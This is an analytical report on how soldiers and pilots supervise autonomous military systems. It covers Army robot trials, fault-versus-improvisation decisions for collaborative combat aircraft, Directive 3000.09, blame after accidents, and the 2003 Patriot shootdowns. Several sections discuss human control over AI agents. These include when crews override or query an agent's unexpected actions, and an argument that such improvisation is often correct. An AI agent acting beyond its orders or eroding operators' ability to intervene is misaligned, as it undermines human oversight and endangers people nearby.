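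The crews also had more equipment to manage. *Cavalry troopers explore future of robotics at Fort Hood* (Franklin, 2022) lists a tethered drone, a jammer against enemy drones, a smoke generator and an autonomous driving function. The soldiers tested whether the robots could spot and avoid obstacles, and whether they could fire on the move. Wallace hoped to hand over the driving in particular, and estimated that 90 percent of what a combat formation does is move over rough ground.

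A technician who maintained the robots' data network told Aliotta that soldiers were "starting to feel comfortable" using robots to scout risky areas, and that they also talked about needing fewer people on a mission. This sounds like an improvement on Fort Carson, but it comes from one member of the team that ran the trial, without ratings or scores to compare with those from 2020. Wallace said that if the Army failed to build something useful and reliable, "it will rarely leave the motor pool."

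### How many soldiers the robots needed in 2023 and 2024

In 2023 the trials moved to the National Training Center at Fort Irwin, in the California desert. RCV platoons joined the centre's resident opposing force in attacking, defending and scouting, Brig. Gen. Geoffrey Norman said in Mobility Engineering Technology's *AUSA 2023*.

Early in 2024 the Army tried a smaller crew at Fort Irwin, with five soldiers in one control vehicle. One soldier drove, and the other four worked in pairs, each pair operating one robot. Breaking Defense's *Army looks to limit early Robotic Combat Vehicle missions* (2024) reported that the crew had to stay within 1,000 to 2,000 metres of the robots in open country, and within as little as 500 metres among trees or buildings, to keep the radio link. Norman warned that at such distances the control vehicles could be within range of enemy guns and anti-tank missiles,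 a danger the robots were supposed to keep soldiers out of.

In July 2024 a cavalry platoon used two control vehicles for four robots, the same ratio. Brig. Gen. Chad Chalfont, who headed the Army's Armor School, said the platoon had needed a third control vehicle, and the unit had one by September, according to *Army advances human-machine integration tests to enhance, fight with combat units* (Lacdan, 2024).

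The subheading of Breaking Defense's *More soldiers, control vehicles may be required* gives three control vehicles for every two robots, twice the ratio the Army reported. This appears to be a slip, because the article itself reports, as the Army did, that the platoon had four robots and went from two control vehicles to three.

| Trial | Control vehicles | Robots | Robots per control vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
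| Fort Benning, 2018 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fort Carson, 2020 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Fort Hood, 2022 | 6 | 12 | 2 |
| Fort Irwin, early 2024 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| July 2024 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| September 2024 | 3 | 4 | 1.3 |

If each vehicle carried five soldiers, as it had earlier that year, the platoon went from 10 soldiers to 15, or from 2.5 to 3.75 per robot. Breaking Defense inferred this because the Army didn't say how many people rode in each vehicle.

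Chalfont said the platoon needed the third vehicle partly to work across different radio networks, and that the soldiers were also learning to talk among themselves while reporting to their company commander. Some of the extra people may have been there to command and communicate, work that a fan-out formula based on operators' time would not count. The increase in people and vehicles therefore does not show that each robot had become harder to operate. A platoon might still need three control vehicles even if better software freed half of its operators.

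### Why the ground is harder than the air

Breaking Defense's *Frustrations mount over Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle autonomy, acquisition approach* (2024) reported that officials expected soldiers to teleoperate nearly every move of the first RCVs. Doug Bush, then head of Army acquisition, called the ground "the hardest thing possible" and said it was much harder on equipment than flying is on drones.

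Part of the difficulty is that the ground's appearance doesn't reveal whether it will hold a vehicle. Jeffrey Langhout, who directed the Army centre behind the driving software, said at the time of the Fort Carson trial that the robots had no sensor to tell a little puddle from one eight feet deep. Coffman pointed out that a human driver who reaches soft sand knows to shift to a lower gear, and that the robots would have to learn to do the same. Aircraft at altitude have to deal with weather, but rarely with terrain.

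The software also stopped for harmless things. In the spring of 2024, Army robotic trucks on Saudi highways registered speed bumps and bridges as obstacles, then halted or dropped out of robotic mode. Each truck had a safety operator at the wheel who could take over. An RCV has nobody on board, so a soldier in the control vehicle has to notice each needless stop, work out what the robot detected and drive it past by radio, possibly while the enemy is shooting at it.

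Dust can cause the same kind of stop, because a thick cloud can reflect enough of a laser scanner's light to look solid. Vehicles raise dust on dry tracks, so a robot that follows another may have this problem all day. The dust also blocks the cameras that an operator would use to take over.

Ground robots can also lose radio contact when a hill, a wood or a row of houses blocks the signal, whereas a CCA usually has a clear line to the fighter that controls it. At Fort Carson, the crews controlled robots up to 2,000 metres away but struggled to do so in dense forest. The robot's video needs a strong signal because it contains far more data than a simple command. Forest is also among the hardest places for the software to drive in, so operators may lose contact where the robot most needs their help.

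A satellite link would solve the range problem but add delay. Maj. Gen. Glenn Dean, who ran the Army's ground vehicle programmes, told Breaking Defense that a delay of more than about 250 milliseconds would be a problem for soldiers driving at 20 miles per hour. A robot at that speed travels more than two metres in a quarter of a second. The operator turns the wheel, sees nothing happen and turns it further, so the robot swings too far. Dean said a delay could also make a robot miss its target and hit something else.

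Maciuba (2025), in *The 10x Tank Platoon*, is more hopeful about remote driving. Ted Maciuba, a retired Army official who set up the Army's office for robotics requirements, thought teleoperating robots across country at combat speeds was impossible until a start-up's demonstration, in which people in Michigan and Maryland safely drove a vehicle in California on city streets and at highway speeds. This suggests that delay is a smaller obstacle than Dean feared, at least on good roads with good networks, but it is weak evidence about driving through a muddy wood while an enemy jams the signal.

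Each radio could also pass on its neighbours' signals, or a drone could carry a relay above the trees. The drone would give the robot some of the clear line of sight that an aircraft has, but the platoon would have one more machine to look after.

### Mixed platoons, recent exercises and Ukraine

*Human-Machine Integration* (Young and Winstead, 2025) describes an 18-person platoon that an infantry company at Fort Moore (formerly Fort Benning) formed in late 2023 to try out robots. Its ground section had nine soldiers. Three wheeled robots called ORIGINs usually carried machine guns, and each needed an operator and a gunner who also led the team. Two more soldiers teleoperated robot dogs. The armoured trials also used two soldiers per armed robot, although those robots were much larger.

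The soldiers became proficient with all of the platoon's equipment in a week and mastered it, including fixing faults, in about two. That is a more realistic guide to training time than half an hour. In exercises, the robots drew enemy fire away from people, but soldiers in the leading rifle platoon often opened fire too early, before the robots could make first contact. The robots' short range and limited power were also problems.

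The Army has also collected far more data on trust than it had at Fort Carson. Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, gathered questionnaires, recordings or both from 114 soldiers at six events, mostly with armed drones and robot dogs. They hadn't yet reported how much the soldiers trusted the machines. Their new questionnaire might not measure trust clearly, because the answers didn't group together as expected. Breakdowns also ended one live-fire test, after all three drones failed, and kept two of six soldiers from finishing their practice with a robot dog.

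Soldiers at these and related events were clearer about the controls they wanted. *Human Systems Integration for Human Machine Integrated Formations* (Mezzacappa, 2025) lists joysticks and console-style controllers among their preferences. They doubted that voice commands would work in the chaos of battle, and they asked for emergency stops and a display of the machine's status. One wrote, "Make sure the thing doesn't kill me". A soldier with that worry may well prefer to keep some control, even if the software drives better on average.

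Exercises in 2026 have put more weight on autonomy. *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that soldiers at Fort Bragg spent part of August testing how uncrewed systems could help them breach obstacles. *Army tests autonomous robots that hunt enemy targets* (Campbell and Slayton, 2026) reports that the Army tested robots at Fort Knox that can hunt for targets and coordinate attacks. *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* (Tom's Hardware) describes a DARPA experiment in which four uncrewed ground vehicles detected, tracked and engaged simulated threats. *ARX Robotics validates GEREON autonomous fleet in major US Army trials* (Singsit, 2026) reports that a supplier showed its ground robots at one of the Army's largest experiments, but gives little information about the soldiers who worked with them.

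These tests don't show how much of the driving people still do. A robot can search for targets by itself while a soldier steers it, or follow a convoy by itself but need a driver where the road ends. *Robotic readiness* (Gourley, 2024) reports that crews in the 2024 trials had already trained with such a mixture, covering miles partly in automated convoy and partly by teleoperation. Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer, is optimistic that the software will catch up. He said in Federal News Network's *Army creates new formations to test autonomous warfare* (2026) that if a delivery robot can find its way from one place to another, "surely your Army can figure this out". But a delivery robot travels on pavements with good phone coverage and doesn't have to cope with jamming.

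Ukrainian troops have much more experience than American troops of using ground robots under fire. Through 2025 they used them mainly to carry supplies, bring back the wounded and lay mines, and they mostly drove them by remote control. The operators typically worked from a shelter, so they could give the screen their full attention, which soldiers in a moving control vehicle can't do. Ukraine's experience is therefore a better guide to remote driving and jammed radios than to how an armoured crew would work with an autonomous robot.

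## Deciding whether a surprising action is a fault

When an agent does something unexpected, its crew can let the action continue, override it, or query it by asking the machine or checking a display before deciding.

Crews may have very little time to decide whether a surprising action is a fault. If a CCA flying at 500 knots one nautical mile to the side of a fighter turns straight toward the fighter's path, it will reach that path about seven seconds after finishing the turn. Before then, the pilot has to notice the turn, think of a possible reason for it and pick a safer heading. If the CCA makes the same turn 40 nautical miles away, the pilot has nearly five minutes. On the ground, the operator of a robot driving at 20 miles per hour toward a ditch 30 metres ahead has just over three seconds, and the delay in the radio link uses up some of that.

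Armoured crews can usually tell the robot to stop, which is often safe while they work out what happened, though not in front of an enemy gun. An aircraft can't stop in flight, so a pilot who overrides it has to choose something else for it to do. Search had a heading ready on the first live flight of the CCA software, but a pilot in combat may not have one.

Many surprising actions will finish without anyone intervening, because a pilot who has time for only one command every five minutes can't override much, whatever the official procedure is.

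### Treating surprises as malfunctions, or judging them on their merits

Search describes the traditional procedure: aircrews assume that a surprise is a malfunction and fix it, or they keep the aircraft within a ranked set of limits. This makes sense for rule-based software because engineers specified what the machine should do, so anything else is almost certainly an error. Tired or frightened pilots can also follow the procedure, because crews can practise it until it takes little thought and they don't have to work out why the machine acted as it did. For example, when the Wingman robot's gun kept firing after the gunner released the safety switch, nobody needed to consider whether the robot had detected something.

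Search argues that this habit is wrong for agents, because an agent's unexpected action may be correct. If a CCA leaves its patrol to avoid a missile, a pilot who orders it back could lose it. If the pilot cancels every surprising action, the CCA is in effect a remote-controlled drone that costs much more. Search writes that "the reason you pay for an agent is improvisation," along with its ability to follow commands without direct control. Search expects that operators without guidance will rely on intuition in combat and reject whatever they don't understand.

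The proposed remedy is an "agent manual" on supervising agents, whichever aircraft they fly. It would divide missions into tasks, such as staying inside a boundary or timing a weapon's release, and rate each task by how hard it is for the agent. Simulator runs would provide a "heatmap" of the agent's reliability on different tasks. Operators would then allow for the quality of the live sensor data and how often they could give commands. A pilot might learn before take-off, for example, that the agent is dependable in rectangular patrol areas but erratic in irregular ones. The pilot would do much of the judging before the flight, which would help with the shortage of time.

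The Air Force already has manuals that cover a mission across many types of aircraft, including those for flight test and for moving patients by air. Search has reviewed three volumes that Air Combat Command drafted on operating CCAs, but says operators still have no guidance on how to tell whether a surprising agent is "smart or broken", and that telling them to "expect the unexpected" would be too vague to help. A manual shared across aircraft types would be easier to correct. If an agent started cutting the corners of its patrol areas, the Air Force could decide once whether this was a fault and tell every unit, without amending a separate manual for each aircraft.

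A U.S. Naval Institute article on autonomous wingmen instead bases trust on predictability. It argues that naval aircrews trust one another and their aircraft because long training and constant checks give them reason to expect "predictable, consistent, and effective" performance. In its view, autonomous aircraft should earn trust the same way, starting with narrow jobs such as that of the MQ-25, an uncrewed tanker that refuels Navy jets in flight. The MQ-25's first refuelling of a fighter made headlines in 2021, but such refuelling will be routine by the hundredth time.

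The article also proposes that the Navy certify each agent for a particular aircraft and mission, much as a qualified F/A-18 pilot still can't fly a P-8 patrol aircraft. This conflicts with Search's plan for one manual across many airframes. Separate certification would catch problems that arise only when a certain agent flies a certain jet with certain sensors, while a shared manual would spread lessons between fleets faster.

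The two disagree less about surprises than it first appears. The naval article calls for software that can adapt to new situations, and Search overrode the first inappropriate turn on a live flight. They mainly disagree about whether crews gain more from unexpected good moves than they lose from the faults they miss while waiting to see what happens. Improvisation by a tanker offers almost no gain, because a pilot flying just behind it doesn't benefit from an unexpected turn. When a CCA is drawing missiles away from a fighter, improvisation may save the pilot's life. Neither side quantifies the gain or the loss.

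### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a CCA takes 1,000 actions, of which 2 percent, or 20, are faults. The crew finds 90 percent of the faults surprising, which is 18. It also finds 5 percent of the 980 correct actions surprising, which is 49. There are then 67 surprises in all, and the chance that any one of them is a fault is:

18 / (18 + 49) = 27 percent

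Correct actions far outnumber faults, so most surprising actions are correct, even though nearly every fault is surprising.

Overriding all 67 would stop 18 faults and cancel 49 good moves. This is worthwhile if one unchecked fault does more than 49/18, or about 2.7, times as much harm as cancelling one good move. The harm from cancelling a good move is the difference between its result and the result of the pilot's order, which will often be small. A CCA that cuts a corner may cover slightly more ground, whereas a faulty turn next to the fighter could kill the pilot. So a pilot should usually override a surprise at close range, even though it is probably not a fault. The pilot should usually let the CCA continue when it is forty miles away, where a fault might only waste fuel and a good move might save the CCA from a missile.

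If a crew gains enough experience with the agent that only 1 percent of its correct actions surprise them, the number of false alarms falls from 49 to about 10.

| Invented case | Surprising faults | Surprising correct actions | Share of surprises that are faults | Overriding pays if a fault costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New crew | 18 | 49 | 27% | 2.7 lost good moves |
| Crew that knows the agent | 18 | 9.8 | 65% | 0.54 lost good moves |
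| New crew, agent with a tenth of the faults | 1.8 | 49.9 | 3.5% | 28 lost good moves |

For an experienced crew, surprise is a much better warning of a fault, so the old habit of assuming a malfunction becomes reasonable again. This is a good argument for the naval approach, since crews can get to know a consistent agent. The last row favours Search because, as engineers remove faults, a larger share of the remaining surprises are correct actions. A crew that still treats every surprise as a malfunction will then reject more good moves for each fault it stops.

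A crew that has grown used to odd turns might also stop noticing faulty ones, an effect not included in the table. If the crew found only half of the 20 faults surprising instead of 90 percent, it would miss 10 instead of 2. The benefit of familiarity also depends on the agent having settled habits, which an update can change.

If there is time, querying surprising actions can work better than letting them all continue or overriding them all. Suppose queries expose 15 of the 18 surprising faults and clear 45 of the 49 good moves, and that a fault does as much harm as losing five good moves. Measured in lost good moves, the harm is 90 if the crew lets every action continue, 49 if it overrides every action, and 19 plus the harm from 67 delays if it queries every action. Querying then beats overriding as long as the average delay does less harm than losing 0.45 of a good move. That is plausible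 for a distant patrol and very unlikely for a jet seven seconds away.

Even a quick query takes attention. If a CCA makes 200 visible choices in a sortie, the new crew will see about 13 surprises from that one aircraft, and more than 50 from four.

### Why real fault rates are hard to obtain

Search says that operators should have probabilities like these, but that working them out "will not be easy". One difficulty is that faults in a good agent are rare. To be 95 percent confident that an agent's fault rate is below 1 in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 actions in a row without a fault, in conditions like those of the mission. A simulator can produce that many quickly, but the result is only as good as the simulated sensors and enemies. After a software update, testers may have to start counting again.

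It is also hard to agree on what a fault is. The Pentagon's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, in effect since January 2023) defines a failure as "an actual or perceived degradation or loss of intended functionality", or an inability to perform as intended or designed. It lists causes that include coding errors, jamming, enemy decoys, human error and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. This breadth is useful for safety, because a developer can't dismiss a problem as the operator's fault. But the word "perceived" could also cover a correct turn that the pilot mistook for a malfunction. To work out the 27 percent in the example, someone has to separate real malfunctions from correct actions that were mistaken for them.

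The public also hears little about the tests. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through the directive's review. Secrecy helps keep enemies from learning where an agent fails and trying to create those conditions, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether a crew's trust matches the machine's record.

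A draft defence bill in Congress would improve the records. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved it in June 2026, and it would set up a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It would also require systems to keep records of the data and logic they use to select targets. However, a repository of incidents would not be enough to calculate the fault rate in the example, which requires a count of the 980 correct actions as well as the 20 faults. Crews also have little reason to report a surprise that turned out well. The Pentagon office that would check these systems in realistic tests faces a proposed budget cut of two thirds.

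### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive's best-known rule requires designers to let the people in charge of a weapon exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The Arms Control Association points out that the phrase has lacked a clear definition. The directive permits autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further action by an operator once activated, so the rule doesn't require a person to approve each shot. Most of these weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive this in an urgent case.

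A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, and it needs no such review. According to Search, agents may one day control everything a CCA does from engine start until its return, except selecting targets and using weapons. Such a CCA would count as semi-autonomous even if its flying was hard to predict. People often confuse the categories, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. A crew could easily take "semi-autonomous" to mean that an aircraft will do little by itself.

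The 2023 version has several rules that bear on surprises:

- The services must certify that operators have trained in the system's capabilities and tactics. They must also review the training periodically, so that operators and commanders understand the limits of the system's autonomy in realistic conditions.
- The controls must make clear which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform, and how to switch its functions on and off.
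- If a weapon can't complete an attack within the time and area its operator intended, it must end the attack or get more input from the operator.
- Testers must look for unanticipated behaviour. After later changes to the software, they must check that critical safety features still work.

The third rule makes a query part of the use of force, but none of the rules gives a pilot a way to judge whether an odd turn is a fault. The directive is mainly concerned with the unintended use of force, so a CCA that flies into a friendly jet without firing is a borderline case. The directive also excludes unarmed platforms, such as a robot that only carries cameras. Search argues that amending the directive to cover such cases would make it too detailed, which is one reason for a separate manual.

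A new version of the directive may have replaced the 2023 text since 1 September 2026, when search results still described an amendment as a future possibility. On 5 June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before.

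Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the pace in a letter to the defence secretary a week after the order. Gallego (2026) warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire, and that an enemy might trigger such incidents by manipulating weapons that the military had introduced too quickly. If an enemy could do this, a crew's past experience would be a poor guide, since the fault rate would jump on the day of the attack.

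Observers also disagree about whether the rule on human judgement still applies. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reported that a January Pentagon memo on AI had apparently removed it. But the Arms Control Association still described the rule as part of the directive that summer, and the June order called for an update to the directive, not its repeal. The Senate committee's draft would put the rule into law and define it in more detail, including a way for operators to intervene, a fail-safe return to manual control and enough data to monitor the system. An override button on a tablet might formally count as a way to intervene, even if the pilot never had time to press it.

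### Who answers for an action nobody ordered

Suppose a CCA makes a faulty turn and hits another friendly jet. The pilot didn't order or foresee the turn, but had an override and didn't use it. Under the 2023 directive, people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons must use appropriate care and follow the law of war. Defence personnel also remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI. The directive doesn't say how to divide responsibility among them after an accident.

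Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that blame tends to fall on the operator. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that in a highly automated system, the nearest human can similarly absorb the blame, which protects the system at the expense of someone who had little control over it.

The worked example shows how this could happen to a careful pilot. Suppose the pilot lets distant surprises continue because most of them are good moves. Sooner or later, one will be a fault. Investigators will then have a recording of a strange turn and a pilot who didn't use a working override, but probably no record of the many times when doing nothing was right. If they blame the pilot, other pilots will learn to override every surprise, and the Air Force will lose the improvisation it paid for. Search seems to address this problem.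 The manual is supposed to set out what operators are responsible for as conditions change, because otherwise they will have no reason to trust the agents or accept responsibility for them.

Operators shouldn't escape blame altogether, though. A pilot who ignored a CCA flying toward a friendly base, despite having five minutes, a clear display and nothing more urgent to do, had real control and failed to use it. Crews would also have less reason to watch the software if they could always blame it.

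Hayhurst, Covas-Smith and Harris (2025), in *Data-Optimized Human-Machine Teaming With Robotic Wingmen*, list three conditions for testing whether someone had meaningful human control: people must understand how the targeting system works, understand the situation well enough, and be able to scrutinise the machine's targeting decisions. A fighter pilot might meet the first through training and sometimes meet the second, but cannot meet the third if the decision takes two seconds and the pilot is dodging a missile. Hayhurst and colleagues therefore propose rating the agent's data on seven criteria, such as its security and how far it can be trusted, so that the commander who sends the aircraft knows what risk they are accepting. The commander has more time to decide than the pilot, but rating the data won't reveal a bug in the code.

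Pilots may readily accept blame. *The Complex Relationship of AI Ethics and Trust in Human–AI Teaming* reports interviews with 14 US Air Force pilots, who saw themselves as something like parents to a developing machine. They would feel responsible for its behaviour. They might still trust it after an unethical act while it was immature, but probably not once they thought it had matured. To trust it again, they would want to understand its processing, which they doubted they could do. Their sense of responsibility is admirable, but it may make them easy to blame. Unlike a parent, who has years to shape a child's behaviour, a squadron pilot may have had no part in training the agent or approving its latest update.

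International law could have the opposite problem and find nobody responsible. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) argues in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that existing law governs human decisions and that new rules need to reach beyond individual intent. A pilot who didn't foresee an attack can hardly have intended it. Allies also use different standards. According to The Cove, an Australian Army publication, Britain requires "appropriate human oversight", NATO's principles call for "clear human responsibility", and 42 states backed "meaningful human control" in September 2025. Australia was not one of them. Allies could therefore reach different verdicts on the same accident if one country's pilot was directing another country's aircraft.

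In a control vehicle, several people operate one robot together. Suppose the agent swings the robot around while its gunner is firing, and a round hits a friendly vehicle. The gunner fired the shot, the driver had handed the steering to the agent, and the commander had ordered the advance. Investigators would need to know what each person could see and how long each had to react.

A good manual could help to settle such cases. In the example of Search's patrol area with the missing corner, suppose the agent cuts across the closed corner and hits another aircraft. If the manual listed irregular areas as a known weakness and the pilot had time to choose a different area, much of the responsibility is the pilot's. If nobody had tested the agent in such areas, the officials who cleared it for use bear more of the responsibility. If the agent had handled them well until an update the week before,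 investigators should start with the people who released the update.

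## How coordination between crews and machines breaks down

A crew can judge each surprise well and still coordinate badly with its machine, because coordination also depends on timing and on both sides working from the same information. In *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004) set out what people need to coordinate. They need an agreement, usually unspoken, to work together and to put the team's goal ahead of their own short-term goals. They need to be able to predict one another reasonably well and to redirect one another when conditions change. They also need *common ground*, the shared knowledge and assumptions that make a short message understandable.

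Common ground is lost unless someone maintains it. During an Army exercise that Klein and colleagues observed, an important event appeared on a large shared display. The brigade commander couldn't tell whether one member of the staff had noticed it, and called that person to check. Coordination required this extra work, and a pilot with four CCAs may have to do it four times, once for each aircraft that might have missed a change of plan.

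Human wingmen meet most of these needs by habit. In TWZ's *Navy Fighter Pilots Need To Gain Trust In Pilotless Wingmen*, Lt. Cmdr. Mark Jbeily, a Navy fighter tactics instructor, called the wings on an aviator's chest a sign of trust. Everyone who wears them has had the same training and behaves in a standard way, and after a flight pilots can ask each other why they did something. Penney adds that a wingman defers to the lead in combat.

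A CCA has none of these habits unless engineers build them in, and a software update can change the ones it has. Even replaying the flight's inputs may not reveal a reason that a pilot would recognise. Pilots may never see the aircraft, since Jbeily expects some CCAs could be dozens or hundreds of miles away. People also tend to predict what a teammate will do by imagining what they would do themselves. Klein and colleagues warned that this usually fails with machines. Imagining a pilot's own choices would not have helped anyone anticipate the inappropriate turn on the first live flight of the CCA software.

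Making the machine more adaptable can also make coordination harder. If the machine adjusts to the pilot's style while the pilot is still learning how it behaves, the pilot's mental model of it keeps going out of date.

### Tool or teammate

One response is to make machines behave more like teammates, and the other is to treat them as tools. *A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation* takes the first approach. It argues that capability alone doesn't make a machine a teammate, and calls for much the same qualities that Klein and colleagues listed.

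The main argument for calling a collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) a tool is that the word "teammate" encourages pilots to expect too much. A human wingman who hears the leader go quiet during a fight will wonder why, and may take over part of the leader's job. A pilot who thinks of a CCA as a wingman could count on this help without checking that the software provides it. Nobody expects a tool to notice that its user is in trouble. Calling the aircraft a tool also keeps responsibility with people, and it directs designers' effort toward controls, limits and displays that work under stress rather than toward making the machine seem companionable.

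Klein and colleagues partly supported this view, although they wanted machines to be team players. They wrote in 2004 that no existing or foreseeable automation could enter fully into the kind of agreement people make with each other, and that future agents might be teammates only in the way a young child or a novice can be. Software has since become far better at conversation, but an agent that can explain its plan fluently may still keep following it after it has stopped making sense.

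The comparison with a tool also has a weakness, because a tool does not act on its own. A pilot who thinks of a CCA as a long-range missile rack may not expect it to start anything unprompted, such as leaving its patrol, and will then be slow to notice when it does. Hayhurst and colleagues describe a newer approach in which designers treat the machine as the human's teammate and try to use people's inventiveness rather than make up for their weaknesses.

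A design can take something from each side. *Human–Autonomy Teaming* describes IMPACT, an Air Force system in which one operator directs several uncrewed vehicles by choosing a "play", as a coach does. Software agents assign the vehicles' tasks. The operator can change any part of the play at any time, and the agents then reassign the vehicles to fit. Its developers call this a team design, but for the operator it works like a good tool. For combat, it seems best for engineers to make the machine as predictable and responsive as a good wingman, and for crews to assume nothing about its loyalty or common sense.

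### How five common failures develop

A crew can misread what the machine is doing. Klein and colleagues recall classic studies of airliners, whose flight management systems sometimes left pilots wondering what the automation was doing, why, and what it would do next. A CCA might finish a patrol and switch to escorting another aircraft, as its orders allow, while the pilot is busy and misses the message about the switch. Because the CCA is still flying in the north, the pilot assumes that it is still searching there and points the fighter's own radar south, leaving nobody watching the north. This can happen without overtrust or undertrust, because the pilot may judge correctly how well the CCA patrols but be wrong about whether it is patrolling.

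Old information can produce a similar gap when a link drops. Suppose a pilot orders a CCA to a meeting point and the link fails a few seconds later. The pilot then detects a missile radar near that point and orders the CCA to a different one. The second order never arrives, so the CCA continues to the first point. The pilot's display still shows the CCA's last reported position, and the pilot takes its silence as agreement. After two minutes at 500 knots, the CCA is about 31 kilometres from the position on the display, although both it and the pilot have acted sensibly on the information they had. Klein and colleagues say that people who drop out of a joint task must signal this to the others, but a broken link cuts off the CCA and its means of signalling at the same moment. Penney wants CCAs to keep working without communications, which protects the mission but gives the CCA's actions more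 time to diverge from what the pilot expects. Trust is not the root of this failure either, though a crew that overtrusts its display will take longer to discover it.

Micromanagement usually comes from undertrust. A pilot who doubts the CCA and is busy entering waypoints for a simple patrol notices an enemy late and sends a hurried correction. The CCA seems stupid because it has been following waypoints that no longer make sense. The pilot trusts it less and makes the next order more detailed. A crew can get stuck in this loop even if the CCA would have flown the original patrol well. Soldiers at Fort Carson preferred working by hand, which carries the same risk, although low trust may have been the right response to those robots.

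Crews usually stop checking a machine because they trust it too much, and the machine can make this worse by masking problems. Klein and colleagues give the example of ice building up on one wing of an airliner. The autopilot corrects for the uneven lift without alerting the crew, and the flight feels normal. The correction grows until the autopilot nears its limit, and the crew then takes over late and unprepared, with the aircraft already pulling to one side. The standard remedy is an alarm set to a fixed threshold, but in practice it tends to sound too often and too early, or too late to help. An overloaded crew may also stop checking a machine that it doesn't trust at all.

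Two vehicles can also choose the same target or move into the same space. Suppose two CCAs approach two enemy aircraft, and each agent picks the nearer enemy. If the same enemy is nearer to both, they attack it together and leave the other free. The agents could divide the targets over a working link, but without one they need a rule that engineers or crews set in advance. Similarly, if a fighter breaks left to avoid a missile just as the CCA on its left breaks right, they turn into each other's path. Both moves might have been correct for an aircraft flying alone, but they were not coordinated, and this can happen whatever the pilot's level of trust.

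### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The best-documented deaths from this kind of breakdown involved Patriot, a US Army missile system that uses a radar, a control station and launchers to shoot down aircraft and missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly jets, a British Tornado in March and a US Navy F-18 in early April, killing the Tornado's two crew members and the F-18's pilot.

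*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) is an account by an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who has worked with Patriot since the late 1970s. The Army asked the laboratory to examine the human side of the shootdowns. Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The Army took the logic of the automatic mode from Safeguard, an earlier system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where friendly aircraft were not a concern. Patriot operates in lower and far more crowded airspace, so it has many more chances to misidentify something. Hawley writes that the automatic mode has few points where an operator can influence a decision without switching the mode off.

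In the first shootdown, Patriot's software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals. Such a missile would have been heading for the battery, and the rules allowed the crew to fire in self-defence. According to Hawley, the crew did what the Army had trained it to do. The Army had also encouraged crews to believe the system was more reliable than it was.

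Commanders then wanted a second look before any further launch. They had the batteries put their launchers on standby but left the software in automatic mode, so that it would track and classify targets without being able to fire. This safeguard helped to cause the second shootdown:

1. Electromagnetic interference made the radar system report a ballistic missile that didn't exist.
2. The tactical director, who was in charge at the battalion's command post, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready". The director meant only to prepare.
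3. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so a ready launcher needed no further permission. The first one available fired.
4. The interceptor turned on its own seeker as it neared the supposed target. There was no ballistic missile to find, but there was an F-18.

Hawley says the director either didn't know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. An Army board later recommended a formal reprimand for failing to stop the engagement after the launch. Hawley thought this was unfair and attributed it to hindsight, because the crew probably never knew it had fired at an F-18.

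Hawley blames the Army more than the crews. He argues that it trusted the system naively, trained operators in rote drills, and didn't accept that supervising a nearly autonomous weapon is a different job from operating one. Overtrust explains the Tornado case well. It explains the F-18 case less well, because commanders had already become warier and added a precaution. The immediate failure there was that the director understood what the order meant for the launchers but not for the whole system in its current mode. More scepticism about the false track would have helped, and so would understanding what the "ready" order would make the system do.

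The account has one obvious bias, because Hawley had warned the Army about automatic mode in a 1992 paper and had an interest in being right. But a senior warrant officer on the Army's investigation told Hawley that the paper had "predicted everything that happened". Crews had also reported near misses with friendly aircraft during the 1991 Gulf War. Hawley counts only 11 engagements in 2003, including the two shootdowns, so nearly one in five hit a friendly aircraft.

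After Patriot shot down the F-18, the Air Force went to the other extreme and withdrew the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers approved each shot. A ballistic missile often arrives before a controller can approve a shot, so in Hawley's view the decision took Patriot out of the fight. Luckily, Iraq had no more ballistic missiles for it to shoot at. The Army later accepted that the system could be wrong and began teaching operators to question its classifications. Hawley reports that similar incidents still occurred in tests of new software, mostly when events did not follow the script.

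### How far a missile battery resembles a robotic partner

A Patriot crew and a fighter pilot with a CCA both supervise software that classifies objects faster than a person can, and both may have seconds to intervene. Both can forget which mode the system is in, and the effect of their orders depends on that mode. If a CCA's sensors produce a false track, a pilot could act on it much as the battalion did.

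The crews' jobs differ a good deal, though. Patriot operators sit in a control station with no aircraft to fly, and their main difficulty is long periods when nothing happens. The general who asked for help described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". A fighter pilot has too much to do for most of a fight. Hawley's evidence about boredom therefore applies better to a soldier who watches a robot guard a road all night than to a pilot in a dogfight.

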